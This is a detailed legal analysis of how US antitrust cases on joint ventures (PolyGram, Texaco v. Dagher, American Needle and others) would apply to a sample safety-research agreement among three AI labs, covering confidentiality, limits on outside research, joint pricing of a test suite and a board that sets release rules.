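The case is better for protecting a secret that one lab brought to the project, such as an unpublished training technique that its partners need to understand to test the model. The partners would only need to promise to keep the technique confidential and not copy it. That promise should exclude anything a partner already knew or later works out for itself.

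The Atlas rule on names shows why that exclusion matters. An agent's separate company could not use the agent's established name, even though the agent's own work had built up some of that name's goodwill. Oberdorfer found this part of the rule more debatable than the rest and said other courts might see it differently. He upheld it because the agents had offered no evidence of how much it would have cost Atlas to let them keep their names. A lab that lost the use of its own earlier discoveries would have a similar complaint, and might have better evidence.

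### Whether access controls could replace the promises

A plaintiff could argue that the labs do not need a use limit because technical controls would protect them just as well. The owner could run every test on its own servers, cap the number of queries, log them, and give its partners scores instead of full transcripts.

These controls would not fully replace the ban on training. The Frontier Model Forum warns that each common distillation method also has innocent uses, which makes misuse hard to detect. For example, both a distiller and a safety researcher may ask a model to grade answers and explain its grading in detail. However, a partner with named staff is easier to watch than thousands of fake accounts.

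The bigger difficulty is that strong controls would spoil the research. Hiding the model's reasoning would remove some of the best evidence of deception. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised AI companies to subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). If a lab did that to its partners, their test results would be useless. Strong controls would therefore probably fail as a milder alternative at step 3 of the rule of reason, because researchers would learn much less under them.

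Controls might work well for pre-release benchmarking. If the owner runs only an agreed set of safety tests, the partner cannot measure coding ability, and the promise adds little. The labs could also use separate teams, much as Atlas used separate companies. Staff who see a partner's unreleased model would not work on competing products for a while, and everyone else would compete as before with the lab's own resources.

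### Warning each other about distillation

The labs already cooperate against distillation by outsiders. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect it. According to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability, and the members' lawyers helped define its scope. Even so, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) notes that the three labs were reportedly still unsure how much they could lawfully tell each other about distillation.

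A warning about a suspicious account is not a restraint, because the lab that receives it remains free to serve the customer. That changes if the labs agree to cut the customer off. The US security agencies found that some distillation requests pass through aggregators, which give their customers access to models from many companies. If all three labs agreed to stop supplying an aggregator that said it had done nothing wrong, the aggregator could sue over a boycott. It would have a stronger argument under Northwest Wholesale Stationers than Atlas's agents had, since it may not be able to stay in business without the leading models. The agencies' advisory recommends that companies share intelligence, but it gives them no immunity from antitrust law. The labs would be safer if they shared the evidence and each decided separately what to do about the customer.

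### When the partners are not small

If the three members of the sample programme were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, their combined market share would depend on how a court defined the market, but it would be far above 6% under any plausible definition.

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates in *2026* (2026) that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on language model APIs, the interfaces that let software use a model directly. OpenAI receives 31% and Google 9%, so the three together have 95%. Their shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 4,000, and the guidelines Bork used called a market highly concentrated above 1,800. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news article on the same estimates, reports that the three have 69% of a broader market that covers everything businesses spend on deploying generative AI,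 including applications. The underlying survey covered nearly 400 US business decision-makers.

Other surveys rank the labs differently. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from the rival venture firm a16z, put OpenAI first with about 56% of large companies' spending on models. The executives surveyed expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Those shares still total 89%. JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* (2025) describes a competitor's unproven claim, made in a complaint, that OpenAI alone had 80% of the US consumer chatbot market.

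In Menlo's figures, the three labs' combined share rose from 88% to 95% in a year, while Google fell from 21% to 9% and Anthropic rose from 40% to 55%. Any one lab could reasonably argue that its position changes quickly, but this is a poor argument for all three together. They were mostly taking customers from each other, and an agreement between them could weaken that competition.

A better argument is that customers can switch to other suppliers. Openly available models account for only 4% of business spending on models but 19% of usage, at less than a fifth of the average price of closed ones. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, also found that 6.3% of the US businesses in one payment company's data paid SpaceXAI, a new competitor, in October, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. A 95% share of spending therefore does not prove that the three labs could raise prices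 or hold back quality without losing customers. But the labs could no longer win as Atlas did, by pointing to their size alone.

Blocking distillation complicates this argument because it may weaken some of the competitors that the labs would cite to show that they lack market power. Moonshot's Kimi models receive 61% of what US businesses spend on open models, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot trained one of these models partly on data extracted from Claude. A court would probably not condemn the labs for stopping fraud, but it might give less weight to those competitors when it judges the labs' other restrictions.

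Losing the small-share defence affects some of the three bans more than others. The ban on training on shared outputs should survive even at a 95% share, because it leaves each lab as free to compete as it was before the programme began. The ban on using safety know-how is much less likely to survive. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all promised to keep a jointly discovered safety method out of their products, a business that wanted a safer model would have few other suppliers. By contrast, if Atlas had forbidden its agents to use a safer packing method on their own jobs, customers could have turned to more than a thousand other carriers.

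## PolyGram v. FTC (2005): restrictions on work outside the venture

Clause 2 of the sample agreement goes further than the use limit in clause 1 by forbidding a member to support a competing safety programme, even with its own money, staff and models. In PolyGram v. FTC, the appeals court that had upheld Atlas's rule refused to let two record companies restrict what each did with its own products to benefit a joint product.

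### The Three Tenors moratorium

The Three Tenors were the opera singers José Carreras, Plácido Domingo and Luciano Pavarotti, who sang together at the football World Cups of 1990, 1994 and 1998. PolyGram sold the recording of the first concert, which became the best-selling classical record ever, and Warner sold the second. When Warner's album came out in 1994, PolyGram advertised its own as the original and cut the price in many countries. PolyGram sold almost a million audio and video recordings in the second half of that year, up from 377,000 in the same months of 1993, and Warner's album still did well.

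The two companies became partners for the 1998 concert, partly because Pavarotti had an exclusive contract with a PolyGram label. Warner would sell the new album in the United States and PolyGram would sell it everywhere else. They would split equally the $18 million advance to the concert's promoter and any profit or loss. Their December 1997 contract also barred both companies from releasing another new Three Tenors recording outside the partnership for four years, according to Muris in *Opinion of the Commission*, the FTC's 2003 ruling. But each company kept its older album and could keep selling it as it liked.

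The partners then worried that the older albums would take sales from the new one, and in March 1998 they agreed not to advertise or discount the older albums around its release date. The agreement nearly collapsed when Warner's overseas division planned a discount campaign and PolyGram threatened to cut its own price in return. In June, they learned that the new concert would repeat much of the music from the first two, and they settled on a worldwide moratorium from 1 August to 15 October. A Warner executive later testified that they did not want customers to compare the albums and decide that the 1994 concert was "just fine for a few dollars less".

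When the companies' lawyers found out about the agreement, each company wrote to the other disowning it, but their executives privately promised to keep it and largely did. The new album still lost millions of dollars. The FTC charged both companies in 2001. Warner settled, and PolyGram lost before the Commission in July 2003 and in the D.C. Circuit in July 2005.

### How the FTC shortened the analysis

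The FTC brought the case under its own statute but applied the same test as under Section 1. It did not try to prove that the companies had market power. Instead it used a version of the quick look with three steps:

1. The FTC asks whether experience and economics show that this kind of restraint usually harms customers. A promise between rivals not to discount is a form of price fixing, and studies of eyeglasses, medicines and legal services had linked advertising bans to higher prices.
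2. If the restraint is of that kind, the defendant must offer a justification that is plausible and that antitrust law recognises. It does not yet need detailed evidence.
3. If the defendant does so, the FTC must show more carefully that harm is likely in this particular market. Only then does the defendant have to prove the benefits.

PolyGram failed at the second step, but the Commission examined the evidence anyway. It found that the moratorium had stopped real discounting and had not changed how hard the partners promoted the new album.

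On appeal, PolyGram argued that the FTC had to prove actual harm unless the restraint was illegal per se. The court rejected this argument in *Polygram Holding, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (Ginsburg, 2005). It reasoned that the Supreme Court had moved away from fixed categories, so a court could presume harm from a restraint with a "close family resemblance" to one that courts already condemn. An agreement about the prices of products outside the venture looked a lot like ordinary price fixing. The American Antitrust Institute still relied on this reasoning in its comments to the agencies in May 2026.

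### Why the free-riding argument failed

PolyGram's only developed justification was free riding. It argued that the joint campaign would interest people in the Three Tenors, and some of them would buy a discounted older album. If the partners expected this, they might spend less promoting the new album and be less likely to make another.

The court accepted that the moratorium had probably reduced this kind of spillover. But what PolyGram called free riding was simply the older albums competing with the new one. The Commission gave the example of General Motors advertising a new sport utility vehicle, which helps other makers sell theirs. Those makers could not lawfully agree to stop discounting in return for a share of General Motors' profit. The agreement would still be unlawful if one of them made the new vehicle jointly with General Motors.

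At the hearing before the Commission, PolyGram's lawyer conceded that if Sony had released the third album and made the same deal with PolyGram and Warner, the deal would have been illegal per se. The supposed benefit to the Three Tenors name would have been the same in that case, and PolyGram could not explain why a joint venture should change that conclusion.

Ginsburg added that if a new product can make money only when its older rivals hold back, customers may not gain much from it. The opinion also quoted a 1980 Supreme Court decision, Catalano v. Target Sales, against PolyGram's reasoning. If higher profits could justify a restraint by attracting new products, an agreement would become legally safer the more it raised prices.

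Free riding worked as a defence in Rothery because the agents were using Atlas's trucks, crews and reputation on their own jobs. Warner, however, needed nothing from PolyGram to sell its 1994 album. Muris drew a similar contrast with Polk Bros. v. Forest City (1985), in which two retailers opened a shared store and agreed not to sell competing goods there, but remained free to compete from their other stores.

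PolyGram might have done better with the narrower claim that the moratorium kept the partners' sales divisions from misusing the venture's confidential marketing plans. It mentioned in passing that they could do so, but offered no evidence that the moratorium was meant to prevent this. Even if it had, the obvious remedy would have been a promise not to use the plans, which would have left each company free to cut the price of its old album.

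### How firm the line is

The case distinguishes restrictions on what a venture shares from restrictions on what its members do with their own assets. Muris came close to an absolute rule against the second kind, writing that the Commission knew of no case in which a court had upheld as ancillary a limit on sales of products outside a venture.

But the FTC's *Final Order* allowed some exceptions. It barred PolyGram for 20 years from agreeing with competitors on the prices or advertising of recordings, except for recordings the companies produced jointly. It also exempted written agreements about any other recording if they were reasonably related to a lawful joint venture and reasonably necessary to achieve its benefits.

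Muris also discussed an example from the agencies' 2000 guidelines, in which two software companies develop a new word processor together. The partners might be allowed to restrict their existing word processors, or even stop selling them, if they needed to monitor each other's contributions or prevent one from misappropriating the other's assets. The Commission did not challenge the four-year ban on new Three Tenors albums, although it also restricted what the partners could do outside the venture. The ban resembles a promise on Taft's list, that a partner will not compete with the firm while the partnership lasts.

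A venture can sometimes restrict its members' outside work, but it needs a better reason than avoiding competition from that work.

### Yamaha's outboard motors

In an earlier case, Yamaha v. FTC, the restrictions covered products the partners might have made on their own. Brunswick, the American maker of Mercury outboard motors, bought 38% of Yamaha's motor-making subsidiary in 1972 (Arnold, 1981, *Yamaha Motor Co., Ltd., Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent*). The subsidiary would make motors for Yamaha to sell under its own name and for Brunswick to sell under a new brand, Mariner.

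The Eighth Circuit held the venture itself illegal under the Clayton Act, which covers mergers and purchases of shares, because Yamaha would probably have entered the American market alone. Brunswick and one other company already had 85% of that market by value. The court also found each of three side agreements unlawful.

The first divided territories for the jointly made motors, which was arguably acceptable, assuming the venture was valid. But Yamaha had also promised not to make similar motors elsewhere, or to buy them from others for resale outside Japan, while Brunswick could sell its Mercury motors worldwide. The court concluded that this promise served only to protect Brunswick from competition with Yamaha in the United States.

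The second restriction was an understanding that the partners would not seek out each other's dealers in Europe and South America. This understanding had no substantial relation to any legitimate purpose of the venture. The third restriction came with a licence to use each other's technical information, and it barred Brunswick from making anything that competed with Yamaha's existing products, except snowmobiles, although the venture covered only outboard motors.

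Yamaha would be stronger authority if the court had approved the venture and struck down only the side agreements, but the court's objections to those agreements do not depend on the venture's illegality. The case also illustrates the harm such promises can do. The president of the largest American manufacturer testified that the company had no plans to upgrade its 25-horsepower motor until Yamaha's new model appeared.

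### What clause 2 would stop

Read literally, clause 2 would stop a member from funding a university group that builds competing safety tests or joining another consortium. It could also stop a member from giving an independent evaluator early access to a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. It might even apply to a lab's own safety team if its tests competed with the programme's.

The labs would be repeating PolyGram's argument if they said that other test suites would draw attention or licence fees away from theirs. Competing programmes may find flaws that the joint one misses, and may push it to improve, much as Yamaha's motor did for its rival. The labs could distinguish Yamaha by pointing out that clause 2 binds all three members equally. Equal treatment is fairer to the members, but it makes the clause worse for everyone else because outside programmes would lose the support of all three.

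Clause 2 also fits badly with the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures. The Act (available on GovInfo) excludes from this guarantee agreements that restrict a member's other research and development, unless the restriction is reasonably required to prevent misappropriation of a member's proprietary information or the venture's results. *Public Law 103-42* (1993) added a general exclusion for limits on members' other activities, with a looser exception for whatever the venture's purpose reasonably requires, but limits on other research remain subject to the stricter rule. The labs would therefore have to show that clause 2 protects secrets or results, not just that it makes members more committed.

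Losing the Act's protection would not make the clause illegal. A court might not presume harm, as the court did in PolyGram, because a promise not to support other research is less familiar than a promise not to discount. It might well want evidence that the clause weakened rival programmes or slowed the development of better tests. A plaintiff would have a fair chance of finding such evidence, because the clause would bind three leading labs.

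### Would the labs hold back their best researchers?

The labs have one argument that PolyGram lacked. All three get the joint results no matter whom they send, so each is tempted to send its weaker researchers and rely on the others to send better ones. If all three do this, the programme fails. This is free riding on something the partners do share, and it closely resembles the word-processor example because nobody can easily check whether a partner is sending its best researchers.

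Suppose a top researcher would produce $9 million of value in the joint programme, shared equally among three labs, so that the researcher's own lab gets $3 million. That lab would get $4 million if the researcher worked in a rival safety programme and $6 million if the researcher worked on its own products. The lab therefore gains least from assigning the researcher to the joint programme, even though that work would produce the most value overall.

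Clause 2 rules out the rival programme, but the lab would have assigned this researcher to its products anyway. With the other figures unchanged, the clause brings a researcher into the joint programme only if that person would be worth less than $3 million on products, which is unlikely for a leading lab's best people. If the figure is between $3 million and $4 million, the clause moves the researcher from the rival safety programme to products. The clause therefore does a lot of damage to other safety programmes and does little to solve the problem it is meant to address.

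A minimum staffing commitment would deal with both alternatives. Each lab could promise, say, ten researchers of an agreed seniority for the full two years, and could support any other programme with the rest of its staff. The commitment would not restrict work outside the venture, because it specifies only what each member contributes.

The labs would reply, correctly, that they can count the researchers sent under a contract but can't measure their talent. They could reduce the problem by naming the researchers in advance, letting the programme's director reject unsuitable ones, and cutting a lab's share of the licence income if it sends too few. But these terms wouldn't show whether a seconded researcher was saving the best ideas for somebody else.

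The labs could restrict the individuals for that purpose. A seconded researcher would work full time on the programme and could not assist a competing one until the secondment ended. Someone who had studied a partner's unreleased model might have to stay away from competing programmes for a few months longer. Such a limit applies to the person the lab has lent, as Atlas's rule applied to its trucks. It would also protect secrets better than clause 2 does, because information can pass between programmes through a researcher who works on both, but not through a donation to a university.

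Because these two terms are available, clause 2 would probably not be reasonably necessary. If a court accepted it as ancillary, a plaintiff could still propose the same terms as less restrictive alternatives at step 3 of the rule of reason. The labs would need evidence that they had tried or at least seriously considered staffing commitments and had good reason to think they would not work.

The history of the venture would matter too. In PolyGram, the Commission noted that the partners had committed to the new album months before anyone discussed a moratorium, and that Warner had at first planned to release it without PolyGram. The labs could avoid part of this problem by putting clause 2 in the original contract. But a plaintiff would point out that in 2025 OpenAI exchanged safety tests with Anthropic and gave outside evaluators access to its models. The labs could fairly answer that the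 exchange covered only released models and needed much less from each side than a two-year programme would.

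## Texaco v. Dagher (2006): decisions about the venture's own product

The FTC's order against PolyGram left the company free to agree on prices for recordings it produced jointly with a competitor. Clause 3 of the sample agreement depends on the same kind of freedom, because it lets the programme set one licence fee for the test suite the three labs build together. In Texaco v. Dagher, the leading case, the Supreme Court held that a genuine joint venture does not automatically break the law by setting one price for its own products, even if they carry the brands of two former rivals.

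### Equilon and its single price

In 1998 Texaco and Shell Oil combined their refining and marketing in the western United States in a company called Equilon. Shell owned 56% and Texaco 44%. A sister venture, Motiva, did the same in the East with a Saudi partner. Together the two ventures had 12 refineries and about 22,000 branded service stations, and were forecast to save up to $800 million a year. Texaco and Shell promised not to compete with either venture.

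The FTC reviewed the plan as if it were a merger. It objected to the original version's effect on seven markets, and accepted a revised version after the companies agreed to sell some assets. Neither the FTC nor the four western states that approved Equilon put any condition on its prices.

Equilon went on selling both brands. The Ninth Circuit's *Dagher v. Saudi Refining Inc* (2004) describes how each had its own additives, trademark and marketing. Texaco's customers tended to be rural and working-class, while Shell's were richer and more urban. Yet one person at Equilon set a single price for both brands in each area. Between September 1998 and February 1999, crude oil fell from $12 to $10 a barrel, a drop of about 5 cents a gallon, while Equilon raised its petrol prices by 40 cents a gallon in Los Angeles and 30 cents in Seattle and Portland.

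A class of 23,000 station owners sued under Section 1. They relied only on the per se rule and the quick look, and disclaimed the ordinary rule of reason. They therefore did not have to prove market power, or that the single price had caused the increases, but their claim would fail if the courts rejected both approaches.

### What the Ninth Circuit wanted explained

The district court ruled for the oil companies before trial. The Ninth Circuit revived the case in 2004 by two votes to one. Judge Stephen Reinhardt accepted that a venture like Equilon could be legitimate, but concluded that the companies had not shown the single price was reasonably necessary to its legitimate aims. One of their executives had testified that the expected savings had "nothing to do with pricing", and two brands with different customers would probably have had different prices at least some of the time.

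The companies answered that any business must be free to price what it sells. Reinhardt thought this argument would let rivals set up joint ventures as fronts for price fixing. If Coca-Cola and Pepsi formed a venture to research new flavours, they could not use it to set a minimum price for all their soda. He also pointed to evidence that Texaco and Shell had settled on a single price before Equilon existed, when they were still competitors.

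But Reinhardt conceded that he would have analysed the case differently if the companies had developed a new product together or merged their two brands. Judge Ferdinand Fernandez, dissenting, could not see why keeping two brands should matter when Equilon owned the whole business. He compared a venture that could not safely price its own goods to a manticore, a mythical beast with a lion's body and a scorpion's tail.

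### Why the Supreme Court reversed

The Supreme Court sided with Fernandez in *Texaco Inc. v. Dagher* in February 2006, with no dissents. Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion began with the charge of price fixing. He wrote that Equilon's policy might be price fixing literally, but not "in the antitrust sense", because antitrust price fixing requires an agreement between competitors about their competing products. Texaco and Shell no longer competed to sell petrol in the West, where they had become investors in a single seller.

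This was more than a formality because each parent received a fixed share of Equilon's total profit, whichever brand had earned it. If Equilon made a dollar of profit from a driver who filled up at a Shell station, Shell received 56 cents and Texaco 44 cents. The split was the same if the driver switched to a Texaco station and Equilon made the dollar there. Neither parent could gain by taking customers from the other's brand, and both would lose money if Equilon did badly.

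The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners* had supported the companies on this point. It argued that creating Equilon had already ended competition between the two brands, so the pricing policy had none left to remove. Even if a court had ordered Equilon to price the brands separately, the same two owners would still have shared all the profits. In the government's view, it did not matter that the companies might have chosen the single price in advance, because it took effect only after they had lawfully stopped competing.

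Thomas then held that the Ninth Circuit should not have applied the ancillary restraints test. That test covers the restrictions a venture places on "nonventure activities", such as PolyGram's sales of its older album. Equilon's pricing of the petrol it made and sold was a core activity, so the companies did not have to show that a single price was reasonably necessary. Thomas added that the policy would have passed the test anyway. He also rejected the quick look for the same reasons he rejected the per se rule.

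The ruling does not mean that the single price was good for drivers. The station owners had not brought a rule-of-reason claim, so the Court never considered why prices had risen in Los Angeles.

### The blanket licence for music

Texaco and Shell had put entire businesses into Equilon. In Broadcast Music v. CBS (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court had refused to apply the per se rule to sellers who had combined far less. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) had 22,000 members, who kept the copyright in their songs. ASCAP sold broadcasters a blanket licence to perform any of its three million compositions for one fee. Broadcast Music, a rival organisation, sold a similar licence for another million. The television network CBS argued that the composers were fixing prices by selling through a common agent at a common price.

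The Court replied that the blanket licence was "to some extent, a different product" from the songs in it. No composer could offer a radio station immediate use of millions of songs. Thousands of stations could not realistically negotiate with thousands of composers, and few composers could afford to check who was playing their music. ASCAP solved these problems with a single licence, which had to have a price.

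Composers could still sell rights to their own songs directly, and the trial judge had found that nothing prevented CBS from buying them that way. A 1950 court order also limited ASCAP's power over its customers by letting a broadcaster ask a judge to set a reasonable fee if the two could not agree on one within 60 days. Even with these safeguards, the Supreme Court did not declare the blanket licence lawful. It sent the case back for the lower court to consider the rule of reason.

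### How far "core activity" can stretch

Much depends on how broadly a court describes the venture's business. Three labs could say that their programme's purpose is to make advanced AI safe, then present every decision about their own models as part of the programme's core business. Herbert Hovenkamp, an author of the leading antitrust treatise, worried that the concept could let a joint venture "serve as a front for anticompetitive collusion".

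Werden (2007), in *The Ancillary Restraints Doctrine after Dagher*, answers that a sham venture is still illegal per se, and that a court can quickly condemn a real one whose main work is running a cartel. Werden, then an economist at the Justice Department, also stresses that Dagher concerns only what the venture itself does. That is a real limit. Equilon refined and sold the petrol it priced, whereas the safety programme would not build or sell its members' models. (American Needle v. NFL deals with control over members' separate products.)

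Plaintiffs can also challenge the formation of a venture. Thomas assumed that Equilon was lawful because nobody had argued otherwise, and noted that the station owners could have tried to prove under the rule of reason that creating it was anticompetitive.

The government won a challenge of this kind against American Airlines and JetBlue. The trial judge found that their alliance had reduced capacity, flight frequency and consumer choice, according to Bloomberg Law's *American-JetBlue Alliance Meets Critical First Circuit Judges* (2024). The First Circuit upheld the order against the alliance, as Public Citizen's *First Circuit Affirms Antitrust Block on American-JetBlue Joint Venture* reports. Kayatta (2024), writing for the court, explained that the airlines had effectively agreed to operate as one on most of their routes in and out of Boston and New York. Even ICLE, which asked the Supreme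 Court to overturn the decision, agreed that the rule of reason was the right starting point.

This answers the worry about harmful ventures better than the worry that a useful venture will charge a harmful price. Werden thinks that if a venture improves competition overall, nobody can challenge its internal decisions as separate violations of Section 1. Thomas seems to have left more room for such challenges, since he wrote that the station owners should have sued under the rule of reason if they thought the single price was anticompetitive. But he declined to decide whether Section 1 applies at all to joint ventures like Equilon. The law firm Proskauer (2006) notes in a client alert that the decision gives a venture no protection from the separate rules against monopolies.

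### One suite or three tools

Clause 3 is safest if the programme's own staff write the test suite, the programme owns it, and the labs share its costs and income in fixed proportions. The programme would then be pricing its own product, as Equilon did. Broadcast Music would also support the clause if the suite used what the researchers learned from all three labs' unreleased models to do something no single lab's tests could do.

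Suppose instead that each lab contributes a testing tool it already owns and keeps the income from that tool, and the three agree to charge the same fee. Calling the tools a suite would not make them one product. Werden gives a similar example, in which two companies share a system for taking and filling online orders. An agreement to charge the same price would almost certainly not be ancillary, because the companies can share the system without it. He thinks the answer might differ for companies that dispense a liquid chemical from a shared facility, since they may be unable to maintain two different prices. Testing tools are more like the online goods, because one website can list three fees.

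The labs could also sell a single licence that covers all three tools. If the licence gave customers one contract and scores they could compare across tools, it might count as a new product under Broadcast Music. Each lab should then remain free to license its own tool separately, as the composers could with their songs. If the labs promised not to, a customer who disliked the joint fee would have no other way to license those tools.

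It also matters whether the tools are substitutes. If all three detect deception, a customer may need only one, and a common fee means it can't choose a cheaper one. But suppose each tool tests for a different danger and customers need all three. Suppose also that 100 companies would take the set if it were free, that one fewer would take it for every $1,000 added to the total price, and that serving another customer costs nothing.

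| | Fee per tool | Total price | Customers | Labs' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab sets its own fee | $25,000 | $75,000 | 25 | $1.875 million |
| The labs set one price for the set | About $16,700 | $50,000 | 50 | $2.5 million |

A lab that sets its own fee ignores the sales its partners lose when its fee raises the total price, so all three charge too much. Joint pricing corrects this, and both the labs and their customers gain. The labs would need evidence that customers buy the tools together.

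### Whether a research contract is integrated enough

The sample programme, a two-year contract with some lent staff, is much smaller than Texaco and Shell's venture, which had 12 refineries. But the members only need to integrate the business of making and selling the product they price. Texaco and Shell still competed in oil exploration, in aviation fuel and abroad. The labs can likewise compete on models while they sell a test suite together.

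But the protection would cover only the suite. The U.S. Department of Justice supported Texaco and Shell but agreed with Reinhardt that the soda companies' price floor would be illegal per se. Fernandez gave a closer comparison from an earlier Ninth Circuit case, Freeman v. San Diego Association of Realtors. Several organisations had merged their databases of homes for sale but continued to run their own businesses, and the court condemned their agreement on a price for support services. If each lab sells its own help with installing the suite or interpreting the results, it should set its own fee for that work.

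As drafted, clause 3 does not settle who owns the suite or who pays if it fails. The labs could fix this by setting up a company to own the suite, with each lab holding a third. If the suite cost $12 million to build and earned $9 million, each lab would lose $1 million. A lab that only collected royalties on its own tests would not share that risk and would look more like a competitor using a common sales agent.

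The two-year term is a weakness, though probably not a fatal one. Under the now-withdrawn 2000 guidelines, the agencies ordinarily treated a collaboration as a merger only if it ended all competition between its members in the relevant market and was not due to expire within about ten years, but the Supreme Court set no minimum term in Dagher. The greater danger is that when the programme ends, each lab will take a copy of the suite to sell and keep charging the agreed fee, which would be price fixing between competitors. The labs could avoid this by transferring the suite to an independent body or by each choosing its own fee afterwards.

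While the programme lasts, a plaintiff might still challenge the fee under the rule of reason. If business customers come to expect every model to pass the suite's tests, the three labs could charge smaller rivals a high fee for something the labs themselves use for free. To reduce that risk, the labs could let an independent arbitrator set the fee whenever a rival objects, much as a judge could for ASCAP's customers.

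## American Needle v. NFL (2010): rules a joint body sets for its members' own products

Under clause 4 of the sample agreement, a board of executives from the three labs decides what safeguards each member's models need before release. The labs would keep their models, whereas Texaco and Shell had transferred to Equilon the business whose prices it set. In American Needle v. NFL, the Supreme Court held that a joint company's decisions about property its members still owned were agreements among those members, and that a court had to judge them under Section 1.

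### One company for 32 teams' trademarks

Each team in the National Football League (NFL) has its own owner, name, colours and trademarks, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010) explains. Before 1963 the teams made their own deals with companies that wanted to put team logos on caps and jerseys, according to Quimbee's *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League*. In 1963 they formed National Football League Properties to license the logos. The company shared most of the income equally among the teams, and until 2000 it licensed several manufacturers at once, including American Needle, which made headwear.

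In December 2000 the teams voted to allow exclusive licences, and NFL Properties, their joint licensing company, gave Reebok the sole right to make caps for all 32 teams for ten years. If each team had chosen its own supplier, American Needle could have lost the Dallas licence and still bid for Chicago's. Instead it lost every team at once and sued the league, the teams and Reebok. The trial court and the Seventh Circuit both ruled for the NFL, according to Constantine Cannon's *American Needle Scores Touchdown Against NFL In Supreme Court*.

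### The single-entity defence

The NFL based its defence on Copperweld v. Independence Tube (1984). Copperweld, a maker of steel tubing, owned a subsidiary called Regal. A former Regal executive set up a rival business, which accused Copperweld and Regal of conspiring against it. The Supreme Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under Section 1, because they have the same interests. Copperweld could have run Regal as an internal department without making any agreement.

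The NFL argued that its teams were likewise a single business when they licensed their logos. The Seventh Circuit agreed, partly because no team can produce a football game alone. Although the league had won, it supported American Needle's request for a Supreme Court hearing because it hoped for a ruling that would protect more of its business.

The Supreme Court ruled against the NFL by nine votes to none in May 2010. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that an arrangement counts as an agreement if it joins separate decision-makers who pursue separate economic interests, and so deprives the market of "independent centers of decisionmaking". Its legal form does not settle the question. The teams met that description because, to a company that makes caps, the New Orleans Saints and the Indianapolis Colts were two possible suppliers of trademarks. Their need to cooperate on games did not change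 this. Stevens pointed out that nuts are no use without bolts, but an agreement between a nut maker and a bolt maker still falls under Section 1.

The league had a better argument in the equal split of income, since a similar arrangement had helped Texaco and Shell. But the teams still owned their trademarks, and their interests in licensing them could differ. Suppose caps for all 32 teams bring in $64 million, so each team receives $2 million. A popular team whose own caps bring in $8 million would earn more by leaving. The teams had removed that incentive to compete by agreeing to pool the income, and that agreement could not prove that they had never been competitors. Otherwise any cartel could escape Section 1 by selling through a jointly owned company and dividing the profits.

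Stevens accepted that the joint company's decisions were a closer case than a direct vote of the teams, because the company had its own management. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that some decisions of a joint venture, though perhaps not many, may still count as those of a single business. The government had proposed treating members as one business if they had "effectively merged" the relevant part of their operations and the restraint did not significantly affect competition outside that part. The Court found it unnecessary to adopt this test.

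### What happened to the Reebok licence

The Court sent the case back without condemning the licence, so that the lower courts could apply the rule of reason. Barclay Damon's *NFL's Drive for "Single Entity" Antitrust Immunity Blocked* (2010) pointed out that the league might still win under that test. With no rival selling the same logos, Reebok might have invested more in design and advertising, but it might also have charged more for caps.

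In 2014 a district judge refused to decide the case for the NFL without a trial, and the parties settled in 2015. No court ruled on whether the licence was lawful.

### Why incorporation would not save clause 4

If the labs set up a joint company with its own chief executive and had its board issue the release rules, they could argue that each rule was the company's own decision. After American Needle, that argument would probably fail because the labs would still own competing models and their executives would be voting on what each lab may sell.

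Replacing the executives with independent scientists wouldn't remove the agreement either, because each lab would still have promised the other two that it would obey the board. The scientists' independence would help later, when a court asks whether the rules are reasonable, because the scientists would gain nothing from delaying a particular lab's product.

The "effectively merged" test would not help either, because even if the labs merged their safety testing into one company, clause 4 would control the release of models that remain outside that company.

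As in American Needle, proving an agreement is only the start of a plaintiff's case. But the labs would have a weaker case for the rule of reason than the NFL teams had, because a football league cannot exist without cooperation between teams, while each lab already builds and sells models without the others' help. To avoid harsher treatment, the labs would have to connect the release rules to their joint research or show that the board is doing genuine standard-setting.

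### Findings, standards and vetoes

Suppose the programme tests a member's new model and finds that it helps write malicious software in 4% of attempts. The board could respond in three ways:

| Design | What the board does | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory findings | Reports the 4% figure and recommends a stronger filter | The model's owner |
| Published standard | Applies a 1% limit it announced in advance and withholds its certificate | The model's owner, which can release without the certificate |
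| Binding condition | Forbids release until the figure is below 1% | The board |

Advisory findings are the safest, because the model's owner remains free to disagree. If the programme also publishes them, customers can compare models and the labs have more reason to compete on safety. However, the labs could use the meetings to settle release plans informally. Even if all three always followed the recommendations, that would not prove a secret agreement, since each may find the advice good. An email promising to follow the advice if the others do would be much stronger evidence. The labs could reduce the risk by sending each owner its results separately and not discussing launch dates.

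A published standard puts more pressure on the owner. A bank might refuse to buy an uncertified model, and an insurer might refuse to cover it. But the owner can still decide that its model is safe for another reason, and customers can decide whether to believe the owner. The labs should define the standard by the result a model must achieve, such as the 1% limit, and not require a particular filter, so that a lab with a cheaper or better method could also pass.

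The binding condition shifts the decision from the owner to its competitors. Suppose one lab has finished a model, a second needs eight more weeks to finish a comparable one, and the second loses $20 million in sales for every week the first model is on the market alone. If the second lab's executive persuades the board to require six more weeks of tests on the first model, the second lab avoids $120 million in lost sales. The executive may sincerely believe the tests are necessary, but an outsider would have trouble telling, especially because clause 4 sets no criteria in advance.

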